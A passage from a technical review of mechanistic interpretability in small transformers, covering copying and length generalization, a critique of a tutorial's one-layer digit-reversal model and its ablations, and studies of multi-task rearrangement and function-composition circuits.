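| ABCDEFABCDEF (second block again) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Each model had a lower loss on the continuation that its rule predicted. The difference was very large for the two-layer model. Its loss of 6.42 on the other continuation is nearly twice the loss from guessing uniformly, so the model was confidently predicting something else.

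The smeared-key model's preference is much weaker, and a strict five-letter look-back must be only part of what this model does. After XYZRSTABCDEF, that rule alone would predict A and give X almost no probability. But the model's average loss over 12 letters is 0.99, so its average loss on the first six is at most 1.98, even if its loss on the last six is zero. That corresponds to a typical probability of at least 14% for the letters of the first block.

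In the training data, the first block and the previous block are always identical, so neither the training loss nor the test loss can distinguish a model that reads the first block from one that reads the previous block. Only one model of each design was trained, and the designs differed in both depth and keys, so the comparison doesn't show that either change caused the difference between the models. Without ablations, it is also uncertain how much each head contributes.

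Still, a copying circuit that looks back a fixed distance can be narrow. If the blocks had eight letters, a head that reads five positions back from H in ABCDEFGH would output C instead of A. Its OV circuit would still copy whatever letter it read, but the model would no longer copy the block. A researcher who moved this head into another model would also move its dependence on six-letter blocks.

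More varied data can remove this shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses the first few steps of training and links the learned mechanism to how much "trigger distances" vary, roughly how far back the relevant earlier token lies. A rule based on position is enough when the distance is always the same, but varied distances favour matching content.

Some accounts of a model's mechanism seem to predict its behavior on new kinds of input better than others. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a synthetic task in which attention patterns on familiar data helped predict responses to unfamiliar data, even when the model did not use those patterns to compute its answer. In contrast, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of transformers trained on balanced brackets and code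 completion matched the original models better on familiar data than on tests of systematic generalization. Sometimes the original generalized when the simplified version failed, and sometimes the reverse.

### Copying strings longer than those in training

In the repeated-block task, the letter to copy is always the same distance back, whereas in ordinary copying that distance grows with the string. Longer strings in ordinary copying therefore test whether a model has learned to copy in general.

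Early work tied success on this test to the training data. In one experiment behind their RASP-L conjecture, Zhou and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of varied lengths, with a maximum of at least 60, counted almost perfectly up to length 150, but models trained on a single length did not generalize at all. The repeated-block task resembles the single-length case because its blocks always had six letters.

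Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Models with ALiBi or no position code did much better on long strings than those with rotary codes. The best model used Hard-ALiBi, a variant in which some heads attend only to a fixed number of recent positions and others attend to everything without any position information. It copied 1,000-letter strings almost perfectly.

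Jelassi and colleagues found evidence that the model's copying is less general than it looks. The model seems to match a context of about five letters. They altered random strings so that one group of letters occurred twice, usually with different letters after it. Repeated groups of up to four letters made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the group had five or more.

Random strings rarely contain the repeated groups of letters that make this method fail. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, with an alphabet of $D$ letters, the chance that a random string of length $L$ contains a repeated group of $n$ letters is below $L^2D^{-n}$. With 26 letters and groups of five, the bound is about 0.02% for strings of 50 letters and 8% for strings of 1,000. A model can therefore pass a test on random strings 20 times as long as those it was trained on, even if its algorithm fails on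 many strings that are much shorter.

No plain RASP-L program is known for copying strings with repeated letters. For these strings, *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) proposes running the same layers repeatedly, with more steps for harder inputs, and reports better length generalization than its baselines across a set of tasks that includes copying. Scale alone can make the difficulty with repeated letters hard to detect on short inputs. Veitsman and colleagues found that pretrained language models copied strings with repeated characters almost perfectly up to length 50, the longest they tried in that test.

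In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of string as well as its length. They trained models with one layer and with 12 layers on strings of up to 100 zeros and ones. When both symbols were equally common in training, the models copied new strings of that kind perfectly but did poorly on strings where one symbol was more common. When the training strings had varying proportions of the two symbols, the models copied all the tested kinds almost perfectly at lengths seen in training, but with standard position codes they still failed on longer strings.

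In the same study, Wen and colleagues examined a small two-layer model with rotary codes. On a string the model copied incorrectly, some first-layer heads attended to the markers around the input, which could help locate positions. Other attention went to tokens a fixed distance away, as in the first step of induction. The second layer attended to the correct positions and to nearby wrong ones at regular intervals. They conclude that the model mixes position-based and content-based copying. The attention maps fit this explanation but don't show how much each method contributes to the output.

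They also prove that no one-layer transformer whose position code depends only on distance can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. To fix this, they give each token a row and a column, and start a new row after every line break. If the input and the copy are on separate lines, the letter the model needs to read is always at the same column offset. A one-layer model with this code copied strings about 1,000 times longer than those in training. This code restores the constant distance that made the repeated-block task easy, but it depends on the line break. Wen and colleagues' learned version also works with another separator.

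*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports that pretrained models fine-tuned on random strings of up to 50 characters are nearly 100% accurate on short strings but fail abruptly beyond a length that varies by model. It attributes this failure to a limit on how many sequences a fixed transformer can produce. However, a copying rule that breaks down at a certain length could produce the same accuracy curve.

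Longer training strings don't solve the problem of repetition either. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, trained models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, 10% of which repeated a single letter throughout. They counted an answer as correct only if the model also stopped at the right place. Just below the maximum training length, average accuracies over three training runs were:

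| Position code | Random letters | Runs averaging about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Rotary | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotated values | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The first five models had six layers, and the last had two. Hard-ALiBi, which did best in Jelassi and colleagues' test on random strings, again copies random letters perfectly but fails on most strings with long runs.

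The hard part of copying a string of identical letters is stopping at the right length. Standard position codes change how much attention each letter receives, but moving attention between identical letters doesn't change the output. The two-layer model instead rotates the value vectors by an angle that depends on distance, so if a head attends to the marker at the start of the string, its output depends on the distance to that marker.

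Guo and colleagues gave the four first-layer heads rotations that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Together, these distinguish any two distances less than $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5005$ apart. Distances of 3 and 5008, for example, produce the same rotations in all four heads. If the trained model uses these rotations to track position, it should copy correctly far beyond its training length and then fail just after 5005.

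Between lengths 2,008 and 5,000, average accuracy was at least 98% for all three kinds of string. At length 5,008, the first tested length past the limit, it fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on strings with long runs of the same letter. On strings of one repeated letter, accuracy was 73%, 91% and 3% in the three training runs. The model can confuse two positions in such a string without harm if both hold the same letter, but if it confuses a letter with the end marker, it can stop at the wrong place.

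## A one-layer model that reverses digits and adds one

Copying and reversing leave every letter unchanged, so they give an MLP little to do. With a task that also changes the letters, we can test whether a trained model uses attention to move them and the MLP to change them. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a tutorial from March 2025, trains a tiny transformer on such a task and concludes that the model does divide the work this way. The tutorial was written for a BlueDot course on AI safety, and its author describes the ablation as very basic. But the author also published the code and some raw attention weights and probabilities, so readers can check the conclusion.

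The input is eight digits from 0 to 3. The output is the same digits in reverse order, with 1 added to each modulo 4, so a 3 becomes a 0. For 0 1 2 3 2 0 3 1, the answer is 2 0 1 3 0 3 2 1. The layout and labels match the earlier eight-letter example, so the model predicts y0 at position 8, and each position $q$ from there on needs the digit at position $16-q$.

The model has one layer with one attention head, a residual stream of four numbers, and an MLP with 16 hidden units, for a total of fewer than 400 parameters. It was trained on 60,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs and reached 100% accuracy on the 5,536 held out. A model this small can't have memorized 60,000 strings, so it must have learned some rule.

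According to the author, the attention head fetches the correct digit and the MLP adds 1 to it. The author chose a task that would require both, reasoning that attention can reverse a string by itself but that adding 1 modulo 4 is non-linear.

### Every held-out input starts with 3

The author writes that the sequences were shuffled before the split, but the printed code doesn't shuffle them. It lists the inputs in counting order, from 00000000 to 33333333, and puts the first 60,000 in the training set. The printed results confirm this. The first held-out input is 3 2 2 2 1 2 0 0, and read as a number in base 4 it is

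$$3\cdot 4^7 + 2\cdot 4^6 + 2\cdot 4^5 + 2\cdot 4^4 + 1\cdot 4^3 + 2\cdot 4^2 = 60{,}000 .$$

If the count starts from zero, this is the first input after the training set. A random shuffle would put it there with a probability of 1 in 65,536.

All the later inputs also start with 3, so the last output digit, y7, is 0 for every held-out string. The second input digit is 3 in 74% of these strings and 2 in the rest.

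The test is harder than a random split in one respect, because no training string starts with 3 3. The model still gets strings that do right, but the held-out accuracy can't show whether y7 depends on x0.

The missing shuffle also makes the four example strings nearly identical. The code takes them from the start of the held-out set, and their inputs differ only in the last digit. The author notes that the attention pattern looks fairly consistent across examples, but four such similar strings are weak evidence of that.

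### Where the head looks

The author prints the attention weights for one example. Whichever of the four it is, its first seven digits are 3 2 2 2 1 2 0, so we can put the digits beside the weights:

| Output | Digit it needs | Weight on that digit | Largest weight on another input digit | Weight outside the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | x7 | 0.953 | 0.045 (x4) | 0.00 |
| y1 | x6 = 0 | 0.935 | 0.046 (x3) | 0.02 |
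| y2 | x5 = 2 | 0.633 | 0.221 (x2) | 0.12 |
| y3 | x4 = 1 | 0.904 | 0.096 (x7) | 0.00 |
| y4 | x3 = 2 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| y5 | x2 = 2 | 0.065 | 0.084 (x3) | 0.85 |
| y6 | x1 = 2 | 0.904 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
| y7 | x0 = 3 | 0.897 | 0.052 (x5) | 0.05 |

Five of the eight rows fit the author's account well, y2 fits it partly, and y4 and y5 don't fit it. For y4, the head puts almost no weight on any input digit.

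The last column is the weight left over after adding up the printed weights. It must go to BOS or to digits the model has already written, both of which the author's printout omits. BOS seems likelier, since heads often use the first position as a resting place, according to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation for TransformerLens, the software library the author used.

The model still gets y4 right, so x3 must reach the output somehow. In a one-layer model, the head reads only token and position embeddings, so x3 is available only at position 4. Perhaps a weight of 0.002 is enough. Or the weight may depend on the digit. Suppose the head attends strongly to position 4 when it holds a 0, 1 or 3, but hardly at all when it holds a 2. The rest of the model could then use the absence of a contribution to identify the digit as a 2.

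All three weak rows need a 2, which fits this idea, but the row for y6 also needs a 2, and its weight is 0.904. Changing x3 to another digit and printing the row for y4 again would test the idea. If the weight rises sharply, the QK circuit is helping to convey which digit is there, as well as determining which position is read.

### Before and after the MLP

The author also converts the residual stream into probabilities just before and just after the MLP. The printout shows four positions for the string 3 2 2 2 1 2 0 0:

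| Position | Digit at this position | Digit to fetch | Correct answer | Top digit before the MLP | Probability of the correct answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.615 |
| 13 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.943 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.953 |

The MLP matters at positions 11 and 13, where the correct answer is unlikely before the MLP and the most likely output after it. At position 8, the correct answer already has a probability of 0.996 before the MLP, so something else has added the 1.

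Position 8 is unusual because it already holds x7, the digit that y0 depends on, so the model doesn't need to move anything there. The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding could turn x7 into x7 + 1 by itself. Elhage and colleagues warn against assuming that the unembedding is the inverse of the embedding. In a model with no layers, the direct path works best when it predicts the token that usually follows the current one, and at position 8 that token is always x7 + 1.

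At all four positions, the top digit before the MLP is the current digit plus 1. This is consistent with the direct path adding 1 to the current digit, which gives the right answer at position 8 and, by coincidence, at position 15. However, three of the four positions hold a 3, so a general preference for 0 late in the string would look the same.

Before the MLP, the fetched digit doesn't have the highest probability at any of the four positions, as might be expected if attention only fetched digits and the MLP only added 1. The author partly anticipates this, explaining that the state before the MLP mixes the fetched digit with the position's own embedding and need not resemble the fetched digit. This is fair, but it means these probabilities can't show that the MLP receives a digit and adds 1 to it.

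The probabilities are also approximate because the author's calculation skips a normalization step just before the unembedding. TransformerLens' settings page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*, lists this step. The most probable digit after the MLP is still correct at all eight positions.

### What the ablations measure

The author then set each component's output weights to zero in turn and measured held-out accuracy again. It fell to 17.67% without the MLP and to 29.19% without attention. Removing the MLP therefore lowered accuracy more, although the author writes that losing attention was more severe.

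These must be percentages of individual digits, because without attention the model would have to guess most of each string and could get well under 1% of whole strings right.

The skewed held-out set makes both figures hard to interpret. A program that always outputs 0 would get 25% of the digits right over all possible inputs. On the held-out set it gets 42.4%, because every y7 is 0, as are 74% of y6 digits and 37% of y5 digits. Both ablated models score below this program.

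The figures also don't show which component matters more. Each output position contributes 12.5 percentage points to the score. An ablated model that always outputs 0 at position 15 gets all of those points, and one that always outputs something else gets none. The two ablations differ by only 11.5 points, so that position alone could account for the difference. The author reasonably suspected that the two accuracies would be closer on the full set of inputs, but the problem is how the held-out set was chosen, not its size.

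Zeroing the weights doesn't fully remove a component either. TransformerLens keeps the biases of the attention layer and the MLP separate from their weights, so each ablated component still adds a learned constant to the residual stream. Mean ablation would be a problem with this data too because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it keeps whatever is constant across the reference inputs. An average from the held-out set could preserve the last answer, which is always 0.

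Recording what the ablated model writes would be more informative. If the MLP only adds 1, the model without it should write the reversed digits unchanged. Scoring its output against plain reversal would test this. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model that sees sums with answers one too high, such as 3 + 3 = 7, and continues the pattern. With certain attention heads removed, the model always gave the ordinary sum, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values specific to each input.

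Other results do depend on what replaces the ablated component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the range of inputs used to find them, but it vanished under zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. For the digit model, this would show how well the rest of the network can do without information from that component, and a badly chosen constant would not inflate the loss.

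### Adding 1 without an MLP

The account also relies on the claim that adding 1 modulo 4 needs a non-linear step. That would be true if the model received each digit as a quantity, since the answer rises from 1 to 3 and then drops to 0. But the model receives tokens, and its embedding has a separate vector for each one. If $e_d$ is the one-hot row vector for digit $d$, adding 1 modulo 4 is multiplication by a permutation matrix:

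$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_d P = e_{(d+1) \bmod 4} .$$

The last row turns 3 into 0, and it is no harder to apply than the others.

The author compares the task to XOR, a function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR depends on the two bits in combination, so it can't be computed by adding a contribution from each bit and checking whether the total passes a threshold. Adding 1 to a digit doesn't depend on the other digits, so a table with one row per digit is enough.

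An OV circuit can act as that table. If the product of the embedding, the OV matrix and the unembedding, $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, equals $cP$ for the four digits, then attending to a 3 raises the logit of 0 by $c$. Combined with the QK matrix given earlier for reversing eight letters, this OV circuit solves the whole task without an MLP.

The unembedding could also add the 1. Suppose a model reverses digits and ignores the digits it has already written. If the columns of its unembedding are rearranged so that the old logit for 0 becomes the logit for 1, and so on, the model adds 1 to every digit, while its head and MLP work exactly as before. The increment therefore doesn't have to happen in one particular component, which also matters for any attempt to join a reversing circuit to an incrementing circuit.

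Large language models provide some evidence that OV circuits can learn to increment. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn Monday into Tuesday or 1 into 2 in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They multiplied out the path from each input token to the logits and counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens they tested, it ranked the next item highest among tokens of the same kind. But this path runs through the model's first MLP before reaching the head. The OV circuit increments the item, but it may rely on an MLP to put the item into a suitable form first.

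A head that looks like a successor head may not do this job. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three language models, each with about one billion active parameters, on sequences such as days and months. In one of them, OLMoE, ablating the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, while ablating the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6 points.

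### How width 4 limits the model

The permutation matrix shows what an OV circuit can do in principle, but the residual stream in the tutorial's model holds only four numbers. By default, the library adds the position vectors to the same stream as the token vectors. Layer normalization then subtracts the average of the four numbers before each component reads them, which leaves only three independent directions.

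The increment fits into this space. In fact it needs only two directions, because one can place the four digits at quarter turns around a circle, at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Adding 1 is then a quarter turn:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\ -1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the unembedding scores each digit by how well its direction matches the result, the correct digit gets a logit of $c$, the two beside it get 0, and the digit opposite it gets $-c$. A fixed bias can keep the logit for BOS low.

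Positions could also go around a circle. Each point on a circle matches its own direction best, so a head with large enough weights could pick out any position. But separate circles for digits and positions would need four directions, and the model has three. The digits and positions could share directions in some other arrangement, so the task may still be possible at width 4 without an MLP. The shortage of directions suggests why the attention weights might be untidy. The MLP may be needed to separate overlapping signals, which is a different job from adding 1.

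### Experiments that would settle the division of work

The first step would be to shuffle the data, repeat the ablations and report accuracy at each output position. One should also train the model several times, since the printed configuration doesn't fix a random seed and different runs may find different solutions. In *String Reversal Example*, Mishra trained four- to eight-layer models on a similar task, reversing strings of letters and digits. With a residual stream of width 64 and strings of length 160, one run solved the task and another, which differed only in its seed, failed completely.

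Training the same model on plain reversal would test whether the MLP adds 1. If zeroing the MLP also ruins that model, much of the damage in the original experiment probably has nothing to do with the increment. If zeroing it does little harm, the claim that the MLP adds 1 becomes more convincing.

Training an attention-only model would test whether the task needs an MLP, and it takes only one change to the library's settings. Success at width 4 would show that the task doesn't need one, though the original model might still use its MLP. Failure at width 4 followed by success at width 16 would suggest that the narrower model lacked space. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes the opposite control for a multiplication task, a model with an MLP and no attention. It did as well as the transformer and learned to generalize faster, perhaps because it received both input vectors side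 by side and didn't have to move information between positions.

One could also keep a component but freeze it at its random starting weights. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that a model with a fixed, random attention pattern matched a fully trained transformer on all the paper's tasks except language modeling and those that require induction heads. For the digit task, freezing the MLP would test whether the model needs a trained MLP or just some non-linear mixing.

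A more direct test of the attention account could replace the head's learned weights with an exact reversal pattern, in which each position puts all its weight on the digit it needs. Accuracy should stay high if the head only fetches digits, but should fall on y4 and y5 if their weights also convey which digit is there. Mishra tried something similar on a model that had failed to learn reversal. Inserting ideal attention into one head at a time raised the share of correct characters by about 10 percentage points in some cases and lowered it in others. The right attention pattern helps little if the rest of the model can't use it, but the digit model already works, so a drop in its accuracy would be easier to explain.

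Patching could then show where the increment takes place. In the string 3 2 2 2 1 2 0 0, position 11 needs x4, which is 1, and the answer is 2. Changing x4 to 3 makes the answer 0. If we take the head's output at position 11 from the changed string and insert it into the original run, the answer should become 0 wherever the increment happens, because the MLP recomputes its output from what the head supplies. To separate the two, the new head output has to reach one destination at a time:

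| New head output goes to | Kept from the original run | If the answer becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| the MLP only | the head's direct contribution to the logits | the MLP's output is enough to change the answer |
| the logits only | the MLP's output | the head's direct contribution is enough to change the answer |

One would repeat this for every position and every pair of digits, holding the scale of the final normalization fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching tends to keep a model closer to its normal states than ablation does. This is especially useful here because the model has few dimensions.

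The logits matter as well as the answers, since both components may contribute to the same change. In one case, Xu found that ablating five heads of a language model cut its average margin between right and wrong answers by about 2 logits but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so the heads would have looked almost irrelevant from accuracy alone.

A classifier trained to read digits from the head's output can't show where the model adds 1. If it can recover the digit 2, relabeling its outputs lets it recover the answer 3 equally well, so its accuracy would be the same whether or not the head had already added 1. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes classifiers of this kind, but uses them to compare the information available in attention and MLP outputs as a one-layer model learns, which they are suited to.

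## Models trained on many functions at once

The digit model always reverses its input and always adds 1, so it never has to choose what to do. A model that learns several functions has to switch between them, and it may use one component for more than one function. Such a component would be a natural candidate for recombination, because it already works in several settings. Four studies looked for shared and specialized components in small transformers of this kind. (Mondorf and colleagues trained another on ten string-edit operations.)

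### Six ways to rearrange a sequence

Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained a decoder on sequences of items that each have one of five shapes, five colors and five textures. The model has to copy the sequence, reverse it, group the items by shape or by color, or sort them completely with either shape or color as the first criterion. Grouping keeps the original order within each group. A token at the start specifies the task. All six tasks only require the model to route items to output positions without changing them.

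The training sequences had 5 to 25 items and the test sequences had 26 to 50. Li and McClelland gave the items random labels between 0 and 49 in ascending order, instead of numbering them by position, so three items might have the labels 4, 11 and 30. The model had to output each item together with its label.

These labels avoid two problems that copying models usually have. The item to read next no longer depends on the length of the sequence, because the model only needs the next higher label. Repeated items are also easy to tell apart, because two identical red squares have different labels. In principle, one head can use a fixed table of scores between the label $q$ of the item just written and the label $k$ of an item it might read:

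$$s_{\text{copy}}(q,k)=\begin{cases}-c\,(k-q) & k>q\\ -B & k\le q\end{cases}\qquad s_{\text{reverse}}(q,k)=\begin{cases}-c\,(q-k) & k<q\\ -B & k\ge q\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is positive and $B$ is much larger than $49c$. The nearest label on the correct side gets the highest score. Items already written never get the highest score, because their labels are equal to $q$ or on the wrong side of it.

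The trained models may do something else, but one layer with one head was indeed enough for copying and for reversal. These are average accuracies over four training runs, for models that each learned a single task:

| Task | Heads in each layer | Order code | Items correct | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | labels | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 1 | labels | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Sort by shape first | 1 | labels | 76.5% | 51.8% |
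| Sort by shape first | 1, 1 | labels | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Sort by shape first | 1, 1 | learned positions | 73.2% | 40.5% |
| Sort by shape first | 1, 1 | sinusoidal positions | 57.0% | 16.5% |

All of these figures are for the longer test sequences. They give the share of individual items that are correct, so they are higher than the share of fully correct sequences would be. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate per item would put at least one error in about 40% of 50-item sequences.

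A sequence of 50 items has to use every label from 0 to 49, so its labels are the same as its positions. The labels help there only because the shorter training sequences have already used all 50. With learned position codes, the vectors for the later positions are never trained. The comparison of codes covers only sorting, and it may exaggerate the advantage of labels because the models with sinusoidal codes had to output each item's exact position, which Li and McClelland suggest made the task harder for them.

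Labels are more accurate than items in copying and reversal, but less accurate in sorting. Copying uses the label to choose the next item and just carries along the shape, color and texture, whereas sorting chooses mainly by those features. *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2023) reports this as a general pattern, in which the models' internal vectors prioritize information that guides attention over information that the model only has to read out later.

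### Shared heads and task-specific inputs

One model could learn all six tasks, but the layout of its heads mattered a great deal, even though Li and McClelland kept the total number of parameters under control:

| Heads in layer 1, layer 2 | All tasks | Copy | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 83.4% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| 4, 1 | 77.9% | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| 1, 4 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 4, 4 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

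(These are item accuracies on the longer sequences, again averaged over four runs. The runs with four heads followed by one varied widely.)

In the best model, which has one head in the first layer and four in the second, all tasks share the first-layer head. That head's output still depends on the task because it attends to the task token. After the first layer, the item vectors cluster by shape in tasks that start with shape and by color in tasks that start with color. Li and McClelland removed all attention except to the task token in the first layer and to the next output item in the second, and the model kept most of its accuracy on grouping and sorting.

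They also zeroed the attention weights of one head at a time. No head was specific to one task, and removing a head usually hurt performance on several. One second-layer head attended to the first item of the next group in all four grouping and sorting tasks, whether the groups were shapes or colors. Another head seemed redundant when the model received the correct previous items at each step, but it affected accuracy when the model had to continue from its own output.

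The 2022 paper calls the second layer the more task-specific one, while the 2023 version emphasizes that the first layer transforms the input so that the second can share computation across tasks. The ablations fit the later description better, at least for grouping and sorting. If the first layer has arranged the items by the relevant feature, a head that finds the next group can work for both shapes and colors. However, that head would need input arranged in the same way if it were taken out of the model. The ablations covered only attention, so they don't show what the MLPs contribute.

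### Separating slots from their contents

Li and McClelland's model learns its six rearrangements in training. A harder test is to give a model a new rearrangement in the prompt and have it apply the rule to other symbols. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) explains how a small model does this. The published version, *Circuit explained* (2026), adds further tests.

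A prompt might be

`A S B | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | B S D = pink blue pink`

The question is A S B. The definitions make A red and B blue, and the last definition shows what S does. S writes the color of its right argument, then its left, then its right again, so the correct answer is blue red blue. The symbols' meanings change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't store them in its weights.

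The model has a two-layer encoder for the prompt and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer and can also attend to the encoder's output. Each attention layer has eight heads. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model got 94% of 2,000 new ones right, according to the published version. (The preprint gives 98%.)

The test prompts combine symbols, colors and patterns in new ways, but the patterns themselves probably all appeared in training. A function of two arguments with an output of two to five colors can follow at most $2^2+2^3+2^4+2^5=60$ patterns.

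Tang and colleagues describe the algorithm in three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce.

1. **Unbind.** In the definition of S, each color on the right has to get the slot of its letter on the left. One encoder head lets *pink* read the position of D, and another lets it read the position of S. The prompt above has D as its 19th token and S as its 18th, so D comes just after S and is in the third slot. Without S as a reference point, the number 19 wouldn't reveal the slot.
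2. **Rebind.** The letters in the color definitions read their slots in the question. B is third in A S B, so the B in B = blue picks up "third". A head in the next encoder layer then passes this from B to *blue*. In the same way, *red* receives "first".
3. **Produce.** At each output step, a decoder head reads the next color on the right of S's definition and picks up the slot stored there. The output head then looks for a color with the same slot in the question, and writes that color.

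For A S B, the last step goes as follows:

| Output step | Color in the definition of S | Its slot in B S D | Letter in that slot of A S B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pink | third | B | blue |
| 2 | blue | first | A | red |
| 3 | pink | third | B | blue |

The vector at *blue* contains both a color and a slot. The output head's QK circuit matches the slot, and its OV circuit writes the color. Since the matching doesn't depend on which color is in the slot, the same weights can rearrange any letters with any colors. The one-hot reversing head also separated position from content, but its slots were fixed places in a string, whereas this model has to find them in the prompt.

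Tang and colleagues also looked for a stored representation of the function itself by training linear classifiers to identify the function from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers did no better than chance. This fits an algorithm that follows the example step by step without first summarizing what S does, but the model could still store a summary in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

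### Ablating and swapping the slots

To find the heads, Tang and colleagues traced the output head's inputs backwards. They usually replaced every encoder head but one with its average and checked whether the output head still attended to the right color. When the output head depended on information from two heads at once, keeping only one wasn't enough, so they removed one head at a time instead.

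The results support the proposed chain. Removing the head that carries slots from the question, along with a similar head, stopped the next head's outputs from clustering by slot. On the other side of the match, the two heads that read D and S were enough to preserve slot information, and removing either one disrupted it. These tests measure what information gets through, not whether the final answer is right. Removing any single head reduced accuracy only slightly because other heads did similar work.

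Tang and colleagues used the steering test to check a more specific prediction. They swapped the position information of A and B at the start of the path from the question, while keeping the output head's queries fixed. A query for the first slot should then find *blue* instead of *red*. The output head's attention moved as predicted, but not when they shuffled the position information at random.

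The answers changed less than the attention did. The logits shifted from the original colors towards the swapped ones, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Completely swapping two arguments would have made nearly every output color wrong, so the model must have kept its original answer in most cases. Tang and colleagues attribute this to two other decoder heads that also write colors. The test is therefore good evidence for how the main output head chooses a color, but it shows only partial control of the model.

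Their account is also incomplete because they examined only attention heads. They left out MLPs because earlier work had found them less important for similar tasks. Finding D's slot requires comparing two positions, 19 and 18. They think a decoder head makes this comparison, but an MLP could also make it.

Tang and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in a second model, with three encoder and three decoder layers, four heads per layer, and up to five arguments per function. It reached 96% accuracy. One of its heads did two jobs that separate heads did in the smaller model, so the same algorithm can be divided among heads in different ways. The algorithm can also depend heavily on the input format. Writing S A B instead of A S B reduced the smaller model's accuracy to chance, because that model always treats the middle symbol as the function.

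### Functions selected by a token

In an earlier study, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder to store functions rather than follow examples. The functions acted on strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of ten. Some were permutations, which move the tokens. Others were bijections, which replace each token using a lookup table where no two tokens share a replacement. Tokens at the start of the input specified which functions to apply and in what order.

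They trained models in two formats. In the step-by-step format, the model writes the whole string after each function. In the direct format, it writes only the final string. Suppose the first function adds 1 modulo 10 and the next multiplies by 3 modulo 10. For the shortened input 2 5, the step-by-step output is 3 6 9 8 and the direct output is 9 8.

In the main experiments there are five places for functions, and each place has its own four lookup tables plus the option of leaving the string unchanged. This gives $5^5 = 3125$ combinations, which Ramesh and colleagues call in-order compositions. An out-of-order composition uses a table in a place where it doesn't belong, and counting those gives $21^5$, or about 4.1 million. Their 12-layer model had these results on combinations it hadn't seen:

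| Format | Functions to combine | Training combinations | Result on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | five tables, in order | about 30 to 100 of 3,125 | almost perfect |
| Step by step | five tables, in order | only the 21 single functions | fails |
| Step by step | five tables, out of order | single functions plus 100 out-of-order combinations | partial success |
| Direct | five tables, in order | 2,000 of 3,125 | fails |
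| Direct | two tables, in order | 500 of 625 | fails |
| Direct | one permutation and one table | 250 of 625 | succeeds |

Training on each function separately did not teach the model to compose them, even in the easier format. After just ten in-order compositions were added to the 21 single functions, the model did well on nearly all in-order compositions. It seems to need training on some compositions before it can handle new ones.

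The direct format is harder because the model has to apply all the functions in one pass. After a table $f$ produces its result, a later layer has to apply $g$ to that result. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a model with this ability won't necessarily handle the opposite order, which needs $f$ in a layer after $g$. To handle both orders, the model might have to learn several copies of each table in different layers.

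A permutation and a table don't have this problem. If $\pi$ makes output position $i$ read input position $\pi(i)$, and $b$ replaces each token, then

$$(b\circ\pi)(x)_i = b\big(x_{\pi(i)}\big) = (\pi\circ b)(x)_i .$$

The two functions give the same result in either order because one determines which position to read and the other determines what the token becomes. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this independence is why the combination works in the direct format. Reversing digits and adding 1 is the same kind of combination, but the digit model learned only one such pair, so its training did not require it to keep the two functions separate.

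### What the MLP adds when the function varies

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that attention selects the function and the MLP applies it. Their evidence comes from the step-by-step models that learned lookup tables. In a one-layer model, each position attends to the token for the current function and to the token that function should change. Strings have six tokens in this layout, so the token to change is always five positions back, the same distance the smeared-key model looked back with repeated six-letter blocks.

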